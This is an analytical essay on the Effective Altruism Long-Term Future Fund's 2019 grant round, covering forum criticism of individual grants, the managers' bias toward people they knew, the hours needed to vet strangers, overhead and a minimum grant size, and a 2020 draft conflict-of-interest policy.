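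One critic called the grant to Lee a sinecure. Another commenter, who had no objection to the books, thought it made sense to take a chance on promising newcomers but expected more evidence from someone with two years in the field. The commenter also pointed out that much of Lee's plan resembled what CFAR already did, and asked why a former employee was better placed to do it. They suspected that members of the Bay Area community found it easier to get funding.

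Habryka planned to ask for this evidence before a second grant, whereas the commenter wanted it before the first. The commenter's standard seems more reasonable for an applicant with a track record. The write-up included favourable opinions of Lee but no examples of what she had achieved at CFAR, so readers could not tell whether the managers lacked good examples or had left them out.

Another commenter supported the idea of helping people between jobs but thought the EA Hotel could do it more cheaply. At the hotel's costs, $20,000 would support one resident for two years and eight months. Many effective altruists also keep savings for a period without work and never use them. If they could count on a shared safety net, they might donate some of that money now. Others worried that people would take advantage of the arrangement, and one suggested a monthly subscription that would give members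 a year's stay if they lost their jobs. The hotel would have been a poor substitute in this case, because Lee wanted to work with the AI risk community in the Bay Area.

The recommendation also led to an argument about burnout in general. Habryka expected it to remain common at effective altruist organisations because their staff faced problems as hard as those at a new company, with little management and no prospect of comparable wealth or status. A commenter pointed out that burnout could still be preventable, in which case work to prevent it would be very valuable. This was a better argument for Lee's project than Habryka had made, but it did not show that Lee was the right person to carry it out.

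### The scepticism about Robert Miles's videos

One critic asked why the fund's managers or MIRI could not make videos about AI alignment themselves, quickly and for much less than $39,000. Another called Miles's videos "unsuccessful".

The figures in the write-up do not support that description. Miles's own videos averaged about 20,000 views, and those he made for Computerphile, an established computer science channel, often drew more than 100,000. He aimed to show technically minded young people that AI safety was a real field with interesting open problems and jobs. Habryka liked that Miles presented these as technical problems without making them political. Miles also talked to researchers about which ideas needed better explanations, and did not sacrifice accuracy for more viewers.

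A CEA employee, speaking personally, replied to the first critic that good scripts, a talent for presenting and a large audience were all rare, and that most organisations made videos badly. Another commenter called $39,000 for a full year's work "a bit of a steal" and thought CEA would struggle to hire someone comparable. A third commenter had used the videos to introduce people to the subject.

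View counts do not measure whether anybody became a researcher because of Miles. But he had far more public evidence to support him than Yagudin or Lee did, because a sceptical donor could watch his videos before deciding.

### Does it matter if a grant looks strange?

The anonymous user who made the remark about "unsuccessful" videos also mocked the books, the recommendation for Lee and a $30,000 grant to Eli Tyre for being good at "facilitating conversations". The user was amazed that another commenter had called these a strong set of grants.

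One reader found the comment rude but thought it had some merit, because managers should be very sure of their reasons before making a grant that looks absurd from outside. People in the community call this taking the "outside view", which means judging a case by how similar cases tend to turn out. The "inside view" is the detailed argument for the particular case. The reader knew the detailed arguments for the books and for Tyre, and thought both were very strong.

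Habryka agreed that a feeling of strangeness was worth noticing, but considered it a poor guide to how much good a project would do. It also depended heavily on wording. Tyre's grant, for example, sounded much less odd when described in detail than in the anonymous summary. When asked what facilitating conversations involved, Tyre explained that he helped people who disagreed about AI risk to understand each other, until a claim that had sounded absurd began to seem natural. He had recently helped to run a three-day discussion between Eric Drexler and Scott Garrabrant, two researchers who study advanced AI. Habryka believed that how strange a project looked was still the best predictor of whether a major effective altruist funder would support it, and that this did great harm.

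The reader answered that a sense of strangeness protects people from cults and frauds when they cannot yet explain what is wrong. The reader also suspected that some objections were really about reputation. Many effective altruist organisations were trying to gain status and influence in universities. Somebody who thought a grant endangered that effort might appeal to the outside view rather than spell out the strategy in public.

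Both of them had a point, because other funders turn down strange projects for good reasons as well as bad ones. A fund that looks for what others have missed will receive some projects that were rightly rejected and some that were not, and it cannot tell them apart by their strangeness. Strangeness is therefore a reason to check a project more carefully, but not to reject it. Habryka had thought hard about the effects of the novel but knew much less about Yagudin. Asking the group behind the Russian edition for a proper reference for him would probably have been an easy improvement.

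Morgan's objection also raises the question of whether a grantmaker's reasons have to persuade outsiders. Many donors used the fund because they could not assess such projects themselves, so it would make little sense for the managers to support only what those donors already found convincing. But those donors still need some way to judge the results. One commenter asked what success would look like for each grant and how the managers would follow up. Habryka wanted to do this, but said the managers did not have the time. He planned to review past grants when grantees reapplied, which he expected many to do.

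This would work reasonably well for researchers who needed more money. It would miss one-off projects, like the book giveaway, and people who had given up and did not reapply. Since those who had done well were more likely to reapply, the reviews might also make the fund's record look better than it was.

### Gaensbauer counts the unusual grants

Gaensbauer, who had urged people the previous July to stop donating, was much happier with this round. He counted 20 recommendations, worth $673,150, that other donors would probably have missed. He praised the detail of the report and hoped the other funds would follow its example.

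He then made a more cautious estimate. After reading or skimming more than 180 comments, he removed four recommendations to which several people had raised objections that he considered unresolved. These were the books, Metaculus, and two $20,000 recommendations for people without a definite project, evidently Lee and Connor Flexman. That left 16, worth

$673,150 − $138,000 = $535,150,

or 58% of the total.

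Both estimates assume that nobody else would have found these projects, but Miles and the Moscow community centre were exceptions, as were Jacob L. and AI Safety Camp. One of Miles's defenders had been considering a direct donation to him, so at least one individual donor had found him without the fund's help. The EA Meta Fund had considered the Moscow community centre and turned it down, perhaps rightly.

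The larger figure also depends on the grants being good, as Gaensbauer acknowledged. Managers could score 100% on this measure by funding only projects that everyone else had sensibly rejected. Gaensbauer compared the fund to an index fund, which buys a little of everything, but another commenter suggested that a venture capital fund was closer. The second comparison is better. Investors in new companies expect many of them to fail and hope that a few will do extremely well, so Gaensbauer's method of counting unusual grants is a weak guide to their quality.

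The cautious estimate has a different weakness, because it treats public controversy as a sign of risk. Gaensbauer removed Metaculus partly because of a suggestion that the fund should invest in the company instead of giving it money. That objection concerns the form of the payment, not whether the project was worthwhile or whether others would have found it. The same critic had asked why the fund did not invest in the forecasting projects of Ozzie Gooen and Jacob L., but Gooen pointed out that neither was a company. Habryka was not sure that a charity could legally own part of another organisation. Gooen also feared that the need for profit would push him away from useful research. When he tried to turn his earlier product, Guesstimate, into a business, the most realistic way to make money was to build specialised tools for industries such as property.

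### Did harsh comments punish transparency?

The discussion ran to more than 200 comments, and some readers thought the critics had gone too far. One worried that if Habryka had to defend every detailed write-up against trivial or rude remarks, he would have little reason to write more of them. This commenter asked people to be charitable, leave out unimportant questions and make the others easy to answer. Another said that EA Funds already struggled to find qualified managers with enough time, and suspected that the harsh treatment of earlier managers was part of the reason. This second commenter suggested that critics could help by spending as much time on the grants they liked as on those they disliked.

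A third reader compared the critics to a parent who, whenever their grown-up child phones, complains that the child rarely calls, so the child calls even less. This reader expected some of the comments to make people less willing to become grantmakers, even less willing to publish their reasons, and least willing to answer questions. Applicants might also refuse to be discussed publicly.

Somebody who hoped to apply to the fund disagreed, arguing that grantmakers had so much influence over the community that they needed to hear as much criticism as possible, even when it was in bad faith, and should learn to value it. The reply was that the post, with more than 100 comments, already had plenty of criticism, and that the managers would learn more from explanations of why something was a bad idea than from many quick reactions.

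One commenter suggested that critics should turn each complaint into a general rule, such as a ban on paying to print books that had not been professionally edited. Habryka hoped the discussion would end in such policies but did not want to require them from the start, because people often notice that something is wrong before they can say what should change. Another commenter objected that people should filter their first reactions. Habryka clarified that they should first describe what they had observed and how it had struck them, and only then draw conclusions or make demands, rather than post any judgement that came to mind. The objector still thought people should reflect before commenting on sensitive subjects.

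Another proposal was to pay managers for answering questions so that the community did not depend on their goodwill. Habryka did not think money would make much difference to him or to most of his colleagues. He later said he was quite happy with how people had received the report and thought the conversations had gone well.

His satisfaction is weak evidence that the harsh comments did no damage, since he was the manager who most wanted to argue in public. Anyone the comments discouraged was also unlikely to say so in the thread. The critics could have been useful without being harsh. People learned the price of the books, the terms of Yagudin's offer and Habryka's doubts about sending all four volumes by asking ordinary questions. The anonymous comment started a good argument about strangeness, but other people had to supply the reasoning.

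Criticism of applicants also differed from criticism of the managers, who had chosen a public role. The report quoted long passages from Lee's application, including personal details that the anonymous user then ridiculed. The managers could have left out those details and still been completely open about their reasons.

### What CEA and two private donors decided

Habryka guessed when he posted the recommendations that CEA would find one or two of them impractical. According to EA Funds, Lee's request did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals, so CEA did not approve it. The managers recommended a revised version in the next round, but CEA declined that too because it considered the project outside the fund's historical scope. A private donor who knew about the application then paid for the project.

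CEA made its first decision on legal grounds, which did not settle whether Lee's work was worth supporting. Its second decision was closer to the view of some critics in April, who had complained that this fund was the wrong source of such support. It also showed that CEA disagreed with the managers, who had now recommended Lee twice. Habryka thought that community building and support for individuals could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, so he interpreted the fund's scope more broadly than CEA did.

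CEA never had to rule on the books because another private donor decided to pay for them while CEA was still considering the recommendation. This counts against Habryka's expectation that there would probably be no giveaway without the fund. However, the donor may have learned of the project from the managers' write-up, in which case the fund still helped by finding it.

Without these two recommendations, the fund paid $875,150 to 21 grantees.

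## April 2019: objections that grants went to people the managers knew

Habryka had turned down some promising plans because he had no time to find out about the people behind them. He thought this probably explained the "skew towards people the granting team had some past interactions with". Several commenters objected to the skew itself, whatever they thought of the individual grants.

### Why a shortage of time favours acquaintances

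Suppose two people send in equally good plans for a year of independent research. A manager has worked with one of them and already knows whether that person finishes things. To learn as much about the other, the manager has to interview them, find people who can comment on their work, and study the case in more detail. Habryka thought this took at least 5 hours and often 10, so a manager with 20 hours to spare can check two to four strangers. The acquaintance is chosen over the strangers the manager has no time to check, even if the manager has no wish to help a friend.

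Habryka also expected the average grant to do more harm than good if managers relied on the application alone. On that view, a stranger whom nobody has time to check should get nothing. He gave no evidence for this, and it is hard to reconcile with the light checking he accepted for Orpheus Lummis. The claim is more plausible for a residential camp, where a bad organiser can hurt people, than for a year of private study, where the main risk is wasting the money.

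In the report published by EA Funds, Habryka defended the preference for insiders in his write-up on Tegan McCaslin, who had left AI Impacts, a research group, and was looking for a new position. He argued that it was easier to move somebody who had already shown skill and earned trust than to find somebody new, which he said was roughly Y Combinator's advice to start-ups. An equally able outsider, he wrote, would need a few years to understand the community and show that people could trust them. This describes the outsider's problem fairly, but a fund that acts on it makes the problem worse, because a grant is one way an outsider could earn that trust.

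### The complaints about the Bay Area

One commenter strongly preferred a fund where living near a grantmaker or otherwise knowing one was not a key part of getting a grant. Another thought EA Funds should not appoint managers who lacked the time to vet people they did not already know.

A third commenter worried that if grants depended on meeting the managers, researchers would have a reason to move to an expensive city even when they could do the same work anywhere. The usual grant to an independent researcher in this round was $30,000, which would have paid for four years at the EA Hotel in Blackpool. The commenter understood why grantmakers might work this way, since assessing applications is tiring, talking to people at parties is fun, and a manager who reuses what they learn at parties can make more grants. The commenter believed that at least three of the managers lived in the Bay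 Area and so probably knew many of the same people.

The harshest accusation came from a commenter who questioned the recommendation for Lauren Lee. The commenter claimed that organisations had a history of setting a lower bar for members of the Bay Area community and giving them "essentially sinecures", but named no other cases. The commenter was pleased, though, with the round's overall geographic spread.

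### How Habryka said he knew about applicants

Habryka replied that he had never dealt directly with about 6 of the 14 grantees he had written up. (The published report has 15 write-ups by him.) He put more weight on indirect connections, meaning recommendations from people he trusted, and on whether applicants had shown good judgement in public discussions on sites such as LessWrong.

Habryka gave the example of an applicant recommended by Tyler Cowen, an economist who runs a grant programme called Emergent Ventures. Habryka's only direct contact with Cowen was one email exchange in 2015, but he respected Cowen's published writing and record as a funder. He counted the recommendation in the applicant's favour, but gave it less weight because he did not know how readily Cowen recommended people.

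He denied choosing grantees at parties, which he found exhausting and mostly avoided. He had worked with many people on shared projects, and thought he learned more about someone's ability from a few hours of this than from an interview, where the applicant is trying to impress an interviewer who is wary of being fooled.

Habryka also corrected the claim about where the managers lived. CEA had chosen the team partly because its members knew different people, and he was the only one who lived in the Bay Area full time. He confirmed that one of the two managers named Matt, evidently Wage, lived mainly in Hong Kong. Habryka himself had lived in Europe and still had strong connections there.

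These replies refute the claim that most of the managers lived near one another, but they leave much of the objection unanswered. By Habryka's own count, he had dealt directly with more than half of the people whose grants he explained. Even an indirect connection can be an advantage, since somebody in a city with no effective altruists may know nobody whose recommendation would influence any of the five managers. The manager who lived in the Bay Area had also written the explanations for grants that made up 70% of the money.

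Public discussion is a fairer route, since anyone with an internet connection can take part. After the August 2019 round, however, a commenter noticed that most people who had received grants for independent AI safety research in April and August seemed to have little or no online presence. The only exceptions the commenter knew of were Alex Turner and David Manheim. The commenter may have missed some people, and others may have written under pseudonyms, but the pattern suggests that private knowledge mattered more than Habryka's description implied.

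### Where the recipients were

The published write-ups, together with what applicants and managers added in the discussion, give a location for 11 of the 23 recommendations.

| Location of the recipient or event | Recommendations | Amount | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | CFAR, MIRI, Tessa Alexanian's biosecurity meeting, Connor Flexman, Lauren Lee | $266,250 | 29% |
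| Elsewhere | Vyacheslav Matyuhin (Moscow), Lucius Caviola (Harvard), Mikhail Yagudin (Kyiv and Saint Petersburg), Johannes Heidecke (Madrid), Alex Lintz (Zürich), Orpheus Lummis (Montreal) | $180,900 | 20% |
| Not given | The other 12 | $476,000 | 52% |

The Bay Area's share was therefore between 29% and 80%, a range too wide to settle the argument. A grantee's affiliation does not always show whether the managers knew them, either. Ozzie Gooen, for example, was doing research at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, but Habryka often met him in person.

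Most of the money in the first row went to CFAR and MIRI, which large funders already knew. The 20 recommendations for individuals and smaller projects totaled $673,150. Of that, $66,250 (10%) definitely went to the Bay Area, and 63% has no stated location. In one survey of effective altruists, 234 of 2,351 people (10%) lived in the Bay Area. The smaller grants with known locations show no sign of a preference for the area, but the grants without stated locations could easily change this.

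Many people who work on AI risk live in the Bay Area, so an impartial fund might send a large share of its grants there, and even a complete list of grantees' addresses would not prove bias. A fair test would compare successful applicants with rejected ones who had similar plans and records. The fund did not publish a list of rejected applicants, so outsiders could not make that comparison.

The table gives some reason to doubt that having managers on several continents spread the grants more widely. Wage lived mainly in Hong Kong and Fallshaw had a home in Melbourne, but none of the 11 recipients with a known location was in Asia or Australia. Few people in those regions may have applied, however, and managers may know people far from home.

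Other funders seem to have favoured Oxford, Cambridge and London instead. The EA Community Fund and its successor, the EA Meta Fund, paid out about $1.7 million between January 2018 and July 2019. On one count, 75% of it went to organisations and people based in or closely linked to those cities, where CEA and many of its former colleagues worked. Most of that share went to 80,000 Hours and Founders Pledge, which any funder in the field would have known, so the grants need not have depended on personal contact.

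### Which recipients the managers knew

The ties between managers and recipients are easier to establish, because Habryka and Zhu disclosed several of them.

| Tie to a manager | Recommendations | Amount | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager lived with the recipient, had founded a company with them, or worked for them | CFAR, MIRI, Anand Srinivasan, Connor Flexman | $250,000 | 27% |
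| A manager had frequent contact or repeated conversations with the recipient | Ozzie Gooen, Nikhil Kunapuli, David Girardo | $130,000 | 14% |
| Habryka did not know the recipient, or did not know them well | Anthony Aguirre, Mikhail Yagudin, Johannes Heidecke, Orpheus Lummis | $133,000 | 14% |
| No clear statement either way | The other 12 | $410,150 | 44% |

At least seven of the 23 recommendations, worth 41% of the money, were therefore for people or organisations that a manager was in close or regular contact with. The true number was probably higher. If 8 of Habryka's grantees and all 3 of Zhu's had dealt directly with those managers, then managers had previously been in contact with at least 11 of the 23, or about half, though some of this contact may have been slight.

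Habryka had one of the closest ties to a grantee. He shared a group house with Flexman and was the main person behind that grant. He had also seen no evidence of Flexman's judgement and competence that an outsider could verify, and together these facts made him more hesitant than usual. The idea came from John Salvatier, who was studying how experts in one field could pass their skills to experts in another. Salvatier had asked for money to hire Flexman, but Habryka preferred to pay Flexman directly so that Flexman could move to other research if the collaboration did not work out.

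When a commenter asked what Flexman had done before, Habryka mentioned managing a small hedge fund, running a research project for the Democracy Defense Fund, doing research at Brown University and scoring well in forecasting tournaments. These details were more useful to a sceptical donor than anything in the write-up, and an applicant the managers didn't know could have listed similar achievements. Habryka had much less information about Lummis, and wrote that with even slightly more time he would probably have contacted them and talked further. Lummis received $10,000, half as much as Flexman.

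In Zhu's grants, people from the same circle both recommended the researchers and would judge their work. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a MIRI researcher, had recommended Girardo, and MIRI researchers were to assess what all three of Zhu's grantees produced. They probably understood this unusual research better than most people, but an applicant whose ideas MIRI disliked would have had a hard time getting either a recommendation or a good assessment.

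This shows that Habryka was right to admit the skew, but not that the managers chose badly. Working with someone provides evidence about their ability, and the disclosures gave readers a chance to object. The managers had yet to agree on formal rules for such ties.

### How many hours it would take to check strangers

Habryka estimated what it would cost to treat everyone alike. He imagined an anonymous process in which managers could not use anything they already knew about the applicants, and concluded that 100 applications would need 250 to 500 extra hours. But at 5 to 10 hours each, 100 applications need 500 to 1,000 hours. His figure is correct for 50 applications, which is how many he expected to remain after the managers had discarded the weakest:

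50 × 5 = 250 hours, and 50 × 10 = 500 hours.

Habryka then halved the estimate to allow for discarding weak applications, which seems to count the same saving twice. The round already required about 80 hours of other work from the managers. Adding this gives 330 to 580 hours, or two to three and a half people working full time for the month of the review. His final estimate was about two people, so the mistake made little difference.

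Each of the five volunteers would have to work 15 to 27 hours a week for a month, on top of their jobs, if they divided the work equally. Habryka thought requiring this would drive away the best managers, because very few people had a record of good judgement in the field and almost all of them worked full time elsewhere, often in senior positions.

But the managers could have given strangers a better chance without an anonymous process. They could have kept using what they knew about some applicants and spent the extra time only on unfamiliar people with good plans. Habryka did not say how many such applicants there were, but checking 20 would have taken 100 to 200 hours, or 20 to 40 hours for each manager over the month. That is a lot to ask of a volunteer, but much less than Habryka's estimate.

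The commenter who wanted managers to have more time thought it would not be unreasonable to have two people work full-time for a month to distribute nearly $1 million. The commenter suggested that if CEA could not find them, the job might pay too little or EA Funds might be distributing too much. Habryka answered that other funders had even fewer staff relative to the money they gave away. He guessed that Open Philanthropy had 15 to 20 people assessing at least $100 million of grants a year, BERI had 2 for about $5 million, and GiveWell had about 10 for $20 million. Another commenter cautioned that BERI was only two years old and had made grants too irregularly to have a normal annual rate.

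Habryka's comparison supports the request. Two people working for a month on $923,150 is equivalent to one person handling $5.5 million a year, which is close to his figures for Open Philanthropy and far more per person than at BERI or GiveWell. The amount of money is also a poor measure of the work. A funder can give one well-known organisation $5 million after studying a single application, whereas this fund had almost 100 applications for less than $1 million. It needed more time per dollar than a large foundation because it had taken on the small projects that large foundations avoided.

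### Overhead and the $10,000 minimum

The fund turned down requests below $10,000, which put newcomers at a further disadvantage because someone the managers had never met might sensibly start with a small request. One commenter found it strange that $10,000 was easier to get than $1,000.

Habryka had defended the minimum by estimating CEA's overhead at $252,000 a year, or $2,000 to $3,000 a grant. A reader with a professional interest in money transfers calculated that $252,000 for one and a half people came to $168,000 each, or about $85 an hour over a 2,000-hour year. At that rate, Habryka's guess of $1,000 to $2,000 for one additional grant implied 12 to 24 hours of work. The reader could not see how exchanging bank details, moving money, keeping accounts and correcting mistakes could take so long.

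Deere's figures from the end of 2019 suggest that the hours were plausible. With the equivalent of 1.3 full-time staff and about 120 grants a year, the average was

1.3 × 2,000 ÷ 120 ≈ 22 hours a grant.

This includes the staff's other work for EA Funds, so one more grant would have taken less time. But Deere estimated that each grant cost CEA only $750, or about $35 an hour. The two estimates differ mainly because Habryka counted what CEA's employees could have earned elsewhere.

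The commenter who objected to this would have counted only the employees' CEA salaries and the 10% of their outside earnings that they might have donated:

($150,000 × 0.1 + $60,000) × 1.5 = $112,500.

This is about $1,100 each for 100 grants. Habryka replied that the right method depended on whether one cared about all the money held by effective altruists or only the money their institutions controlled, and he preferred the first. The commenter pointed out that careful grantmaking makes sense only if some recipients would do more good with the money than others. Considering only institutional money suits the fund better, because the managers were deciding how to use charitable donations, not how to make effective altruists richer.

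By Habryka's figures, overhead was about 25% of the smallest permitted grant. If the managers accepted that proportion, the minimum could fall to about $4,500 using the commenter's estimate, or $3,000 using Deere's. The November grant for the AI safety meeting was also $4,500, and good reports from that meeting were part of what Habryka knew about Lummis in April. The managers had therefore learned something about a person they barely knew by making a small first grant, which is a strong reason to allow more of them.

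One commenter feared that dropping the minimum and weighing each grant's benefit against its overhead would further disadvantage people without connections. If managers estimated the overhead separately for each grant, applicants who were hard to assess would have to meet a higher standard than those the managers already knew. A fixed charge of $2,000 per grant, as the proposer intended, would avoid this, though managers would still need more time to check a stranger.

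### Proposed remedies

One commenter suggested that managers without time to vet applicants should ignore their identities and judge only the proposals. Habryka objected that most plans needed considerable skill, and that an application could not show whether the person had it. His objection was a good one, because the fund often supported people more than plans. Eli Tyre's grant, for example, covered whatever useful projects he might find. In such a small field, managers would also recognise many applicants from the work they described. The commenter's other suggestion, to ask everyone the same questions and compare their past achievements partly anonymously, was more practical. Managers could then have spent their limited time checking the strangers who did best.

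Another commenter wanted the fund to spend about 5% of its money on a paid secretariat. The staff would run the application process, answer routine questions, remove proposals that were clearly out of scope, and ask applicants for information the managers lacked. They might also send brief feedback to rejected applicants and help new managers take over from old ones.

Five percent of the April round was about $46,000. At Habryka's rate of $168,000 a year, two people for a month would have cost $28,000, the same as the Harry Potter books. The fund could therefore have afforded the checking, but finding someone able to do it was harder. Habryka thought the fund should invest more in vetting and that a part-time employee might do interviews and background research, but he was unsure who would manage this person and whether the benefit would justify the salary. One commenter thought it would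 be difficult to bring in two outsiders for a single month, because they would not know how the fund had worked, and suggested that two of the managers take a month off work instead. Others had previously resisted a full-time manager because of the cost and because they valued having several volunteers with different views.

A secretariat was still the most promising of these ideas. An assistant could telephone references, collect examples of past work and ask applicants about obvious gaps without needing a manager's judgement. This would have saved managers several of the 5 to 10 hours needed to assess each applicant they did not know, and managers would still have made the decisions.

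The commenter who had worried about expensive cities wanted each manager to live in a different centre of the community, or to know a different part of it online. They also suggested placing some managers in cheap locations, because researchers would move there for funding and everyone would save on rent. This commenter had met more effective altruists in six months at the EA Hotel than in the previous six months in the Bay Area. Most of the managers already lived outside the Bay Area, so much of this proposal was already in place. To benefit fully, the fund also needed those managers to have time to look for applicants.

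Habryka supported paid help but did not announce a hire, and no manager took up blind review or a lower minimum in the discussion. The committee then shrank from five voting members to four, leaving fewer people to do the checking. In the write-ups for the November 2019 round, Habryka said on the EA Forum that the managers had spent more time than usual restructuring the team, discussing the fund's scope and coordinating fundraising. In 2021, EA Funds added temporary guest managers, who brought extra hours and new contacts.

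## 2019 to 2021: conflicts of interest and the attempt to write rules for them

In April 2019, two managers recommended grants to recipients with whom they had business or employment ties. Alex Zhu recommended $30,000 for Anand Srinivasan, and Habryka recommended $150,000 for CFAR. Both disclosed the ties in their write-ups. The fund had no written rules about such cases at the time.

Zhu wrote that Srinivasan had been the chief technology officer of an enterprise software company "that he cofounded with me", where Srinivasan managed six engineers for two years. The Long-Term Future Fund included this sentence in the version it posted on the EA Forum while CEA was still checking the recommendations, so readers could object before CEA approved the grant. But Zhu mentioned the company as part of Srinivasan's experience and did not discuss whether their history might have biased him. He didn't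 say whether he had voted or whether the two still shared a financial interest, and no other manager added an assessment.

In the report published by EA Funds, Habryka disclosed that he was technically a CFAR employee through LessWrong, which he treated as a possible source of bias. LessWrong raised its own money and hired its own staff, and he felt no pressure to go easy on CFAR as an organisation. He was slightly hesitant to speak harshly of particular people because he worked in the same building as CFAR's offices, but he did not think the effect was large. EA Funds was still editing the report's page after the August 2019 round, so the page does not establish when he first disclosed the tie.

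Habryka admitted some reluctance to be blunt about CFAR's staff, and many of his doubts about CFAR concerned them. Donors therefore knew where to be careful, but they still could not tell how much his colleagues had allowed for his reluctance.

### How the managers handled ties before they had rules

After the August 2019 round, a reader asked how the managers handled conflicts of interest during their discussions. Habryka described an informal procedure. A manager with a possible conflict left a comment beside the application in the shared spreadsheet, and a colleague who suspected a conflict could do the same. The other managers then decided whether that person should withdraw from the vote.

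If a manager had worked with an applicant or was an old friend of theirs, the managers noted it and usually mentioned it in the write-up, but that manager still voted. If the two lived together, the managers usually sought outside opinions as well. Habryka expected a manager to withdraw if the applicant was a current or former partner. The managers also treated quarrels as conflicts of interest, but usually left them out of the write-up.

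Until then, the other managers had always agreed with their colleague's own view of whether to withdraw. They may all have been scrupulous, but because they had never overruled a colleague, this check gave donors little reassurance. Habryka relied more on the veto, since any manager could block a grant that seemed to be based on a colleague's friendship. For one grant in August, he had also written a second assessment because Zhu had a tie to the recipient. A second assessment for Srinivasan would have been an easy improvement.

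The reader said the answer helped them decide how far to trust the fund, and wished it had been in the original post. Habryka replied that he had felt odd about emphasising such an informal procedure, and that he expected to have a more formal policy by the next round.

### The draft of February 2020

Habryka posted a draft conflict-of-interest policy on the EA Forum on 5 February 2020, in *Request for Feedback*. He had written it a few weeks earlier with the other managers and some people from CEA, and was not very attached to anything in it. The managers expected to make many grants to people they already knew, so they wanted the policy to bar a manager from voting in only a few cases. In return, they would be very open about their ties.

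The draft distinguished ties that a manager had to disclose to the other managers, ties that the fund had to publish if it recommended the grant, and ties that required recusal or ruled out the grant. The fund would generally not publish recusals or the reasons for them.

| Tie between manager and applicant | Could the manager vote? | Would the fund publish the tie? |
|---|---|---|
| A current romantic or sexual relationship, or one that ended less than a year ago | No | Not generally |
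| A close family relationship | No | Not generally |
| A substantial romantic or sexual relationship that ended more than a year ago | Yes | Yes, if the manager voted and the grant went ahead |
| The two have a partner in common | Yes | Yes, on the same terms |
| A shared home | Yes | Yes, on the same terms |
| The manager's partner or very close friend works for the applicant or depends on them for money | Yes | Yes, on the same terms |
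| Close friendship, or a significant joint project | Yes | The manager had to disclose it, but Habryka did not specify to whom |
| The manager is assessing the applicant for an unrelated job or grant | Yes | The same |
| Ordinary friendship | Yes | Not required |

Habryka suggested thresholds for the vaguer terms. A past relationship would count as substantial if it had lasted more than two weeks or more than three dates. Close friends would be people who spent about four hours a month together, alone or in a small group. A joint project would count as significant if it had involved at least $10,000 or more than 50 hours of the manager's time.

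An addendum listed further reasons managers might choose to disclose a tie. One was an imbalance of power, such as when the applicant badly needed money or might donate to the manager's own project. Others were a past quarrel, opposing politics, competing organisations, a large favour, and an intense shared experience such as a silent retreat, a CFAR workshop or heavier drug use than is common at casual gatherings. More generally, managers were to be wary if they would find it unusually hard to turn someone down.

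The draft did not cover a manager's own employer, because it supplemented a general policy that CEA was still writing for all its funds. When the forum commenter Larks asked about this gap, Habryka quoted the relevant clauses. A manager's "own organization" included any that currently employed them, had employed them in the past year or would probably employ them in future. It also included any where they volunteered, sat on the board or had a substantial financial interest, and any that employed a close relative or partner. Managers could not propose, vote for or argue for a grant to such an organisation. They could argue against the grant and give colleagues neutral information, usually in answer to questions.

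Under these clauses, Habryka could not have proposed the CFAR grant, and his persuasive write-up would have been inappropriate. Beckstead could not have chosen the 2018 grant to CEA while he was a trustee. Zhu could still have voted on Srinivasan's application, because Srinivasan had applied as an individual, but Zhu would have had to disclose their company as a significant joint project.

### Running an invented case through the draft

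Suppose a manager called Priya shares a flat with Tom, who asks for $40,000 to study AI forecasting for a year. Two years ago they each spent 200 hours building a website together. Tom's savings will run out next month.

Priya has to tell the other managers about the flat and the website. She can still vote, but if she does and Tom gets the grant, the write-up has to mention that they live together. Under the addendum, she has a further reason to be open because Tom badly needs the money. The managers would probably seek extra references, as they had before, but the draft does not require them to. If they used the allocation method they tried in April 2019, Priya could fund Tom's project from her own share of the budget unless somebody vetoed it.

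If Priya and Tom had been a couple until six months ago, she could not vote, and the fund would normally not tell donors about the relationship. If they had separated eighteen months ago, she could either vote and let the fund publish the relationship, or withdraw and keep it private. If Tom had applied on behalf of a charity where Priya volunteers, CEA's general policy would prevent her from supporting the grant.

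In practice, a housemate's vote would count in full, and an old relationship that no longer affected anyone's judgement might be made public. Commenters objected to both results.

### When the person who knows most is a friend

Will Bradshaw found the policy too lax and thought a close friendship or active collaboration should obviously require recusal. An anonymous commenter could not imagine voting objectively on a grant to a roommate, especially if the roommate was financially desperate.

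Ozzie Gooen, a grantee who often met Habryka, was surprised that recusal was a last resort. The committee had several members in different places, so one could deal with the applicant while others decided, much as a company can ask someone else to interview an employee's friend. Gooen thought this might also make friendships less awkward, because the managers' friends would worry less about being judged.

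Habryka answered that usually only one or two managers knew enough about a project to judge it, and they were also the most likely to have a conflict. The managers were part-time, and the whole committee together could spend only about an hour on each grant. If the best-informed manager withdrew, the others would have to turn down some of the best applications or take that person's word, in which case their votes would mostly reflect how much they trusted their colleague. He preferred to get more references and keep counting the conflicted manager's vote, perhaps with less weight.

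This difficulty is real, but the problem of trust exists without recusal too. By Habryka's account, a single manager investigated most grants while the rest provided basic oversight, so they were already taking a colleague's word. Larks added that a judge who steps aside from a case also stays out of the debate, and that a policy achieves nothing if the conflicted manager still makes the decision in practice. Larks wanted other managers to research these applications themselves, which would also reduce the advantage of being "in the community".

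The April 2019 round gives a rough idea of the cost. At least seven of its recommendations, worth $380,000, went to people or organisations that a manager was in close or regular contact with. At Habryka's own estimate of 5 to 10 hours to check a stranger, independent assessments would have taken

7 × 5 = 35 hours to 7 × 10 = 70 hours,

or 7 to 14 hours for each of the five managers. This leaves out unsuccessful applicants with ties to a manager, and some projects would have needed longer because the other managers did not know the subject. It would have been a burden for volunteers, but a modest one for that much money.

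Jonas Vollmer, an adviser to the fund, joined the discussion in May 2020. He saw few disadvantages in recusal, because a recused manager could still give colleagues information and the others would have to investigate more thoroughly. He thought that vetoes were less reliable, because they depended on somebody paying attention, and that public disclosure intruded on people's privacy. He wanted fairly restrictive rules for all the funds.

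Habryka replied that, in his experience, people stopped making the case for a grant once they had recused themselves. He said a close-knit organisation might have hundreds of hours to pass on what a recused colleague knew, but a loosely connected committee did not. He had never seen a group manage this well. He also thought that frequent recusals would penalise applicants for working with grantmakers, and grantmakers for getting to know the projects they admired.

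The argument about incentives can support either side. If managers may vote on their friends' applications, people have a reason to befriend managers, which critics of the April round had complained about. Habryka's point about lost knowledge is stronger, because a fund that looks for unusual projects needs somebody to argue for them, and that person may well have met the applicant through the same work.

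He cited the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre, as an example. He believed that Open Philanthropy staff had helped develop the projects it grew out of, and that the people who knew most about it had therefore taken part in funding it. Ben Pace agreed, and pointed out that chief executives often make sensible decisions about close colleagues, including when to dismiss them. But an executive whose friend performs badly has to deal with the results, whereas a volunteer manager might never hear how a grant turned out.

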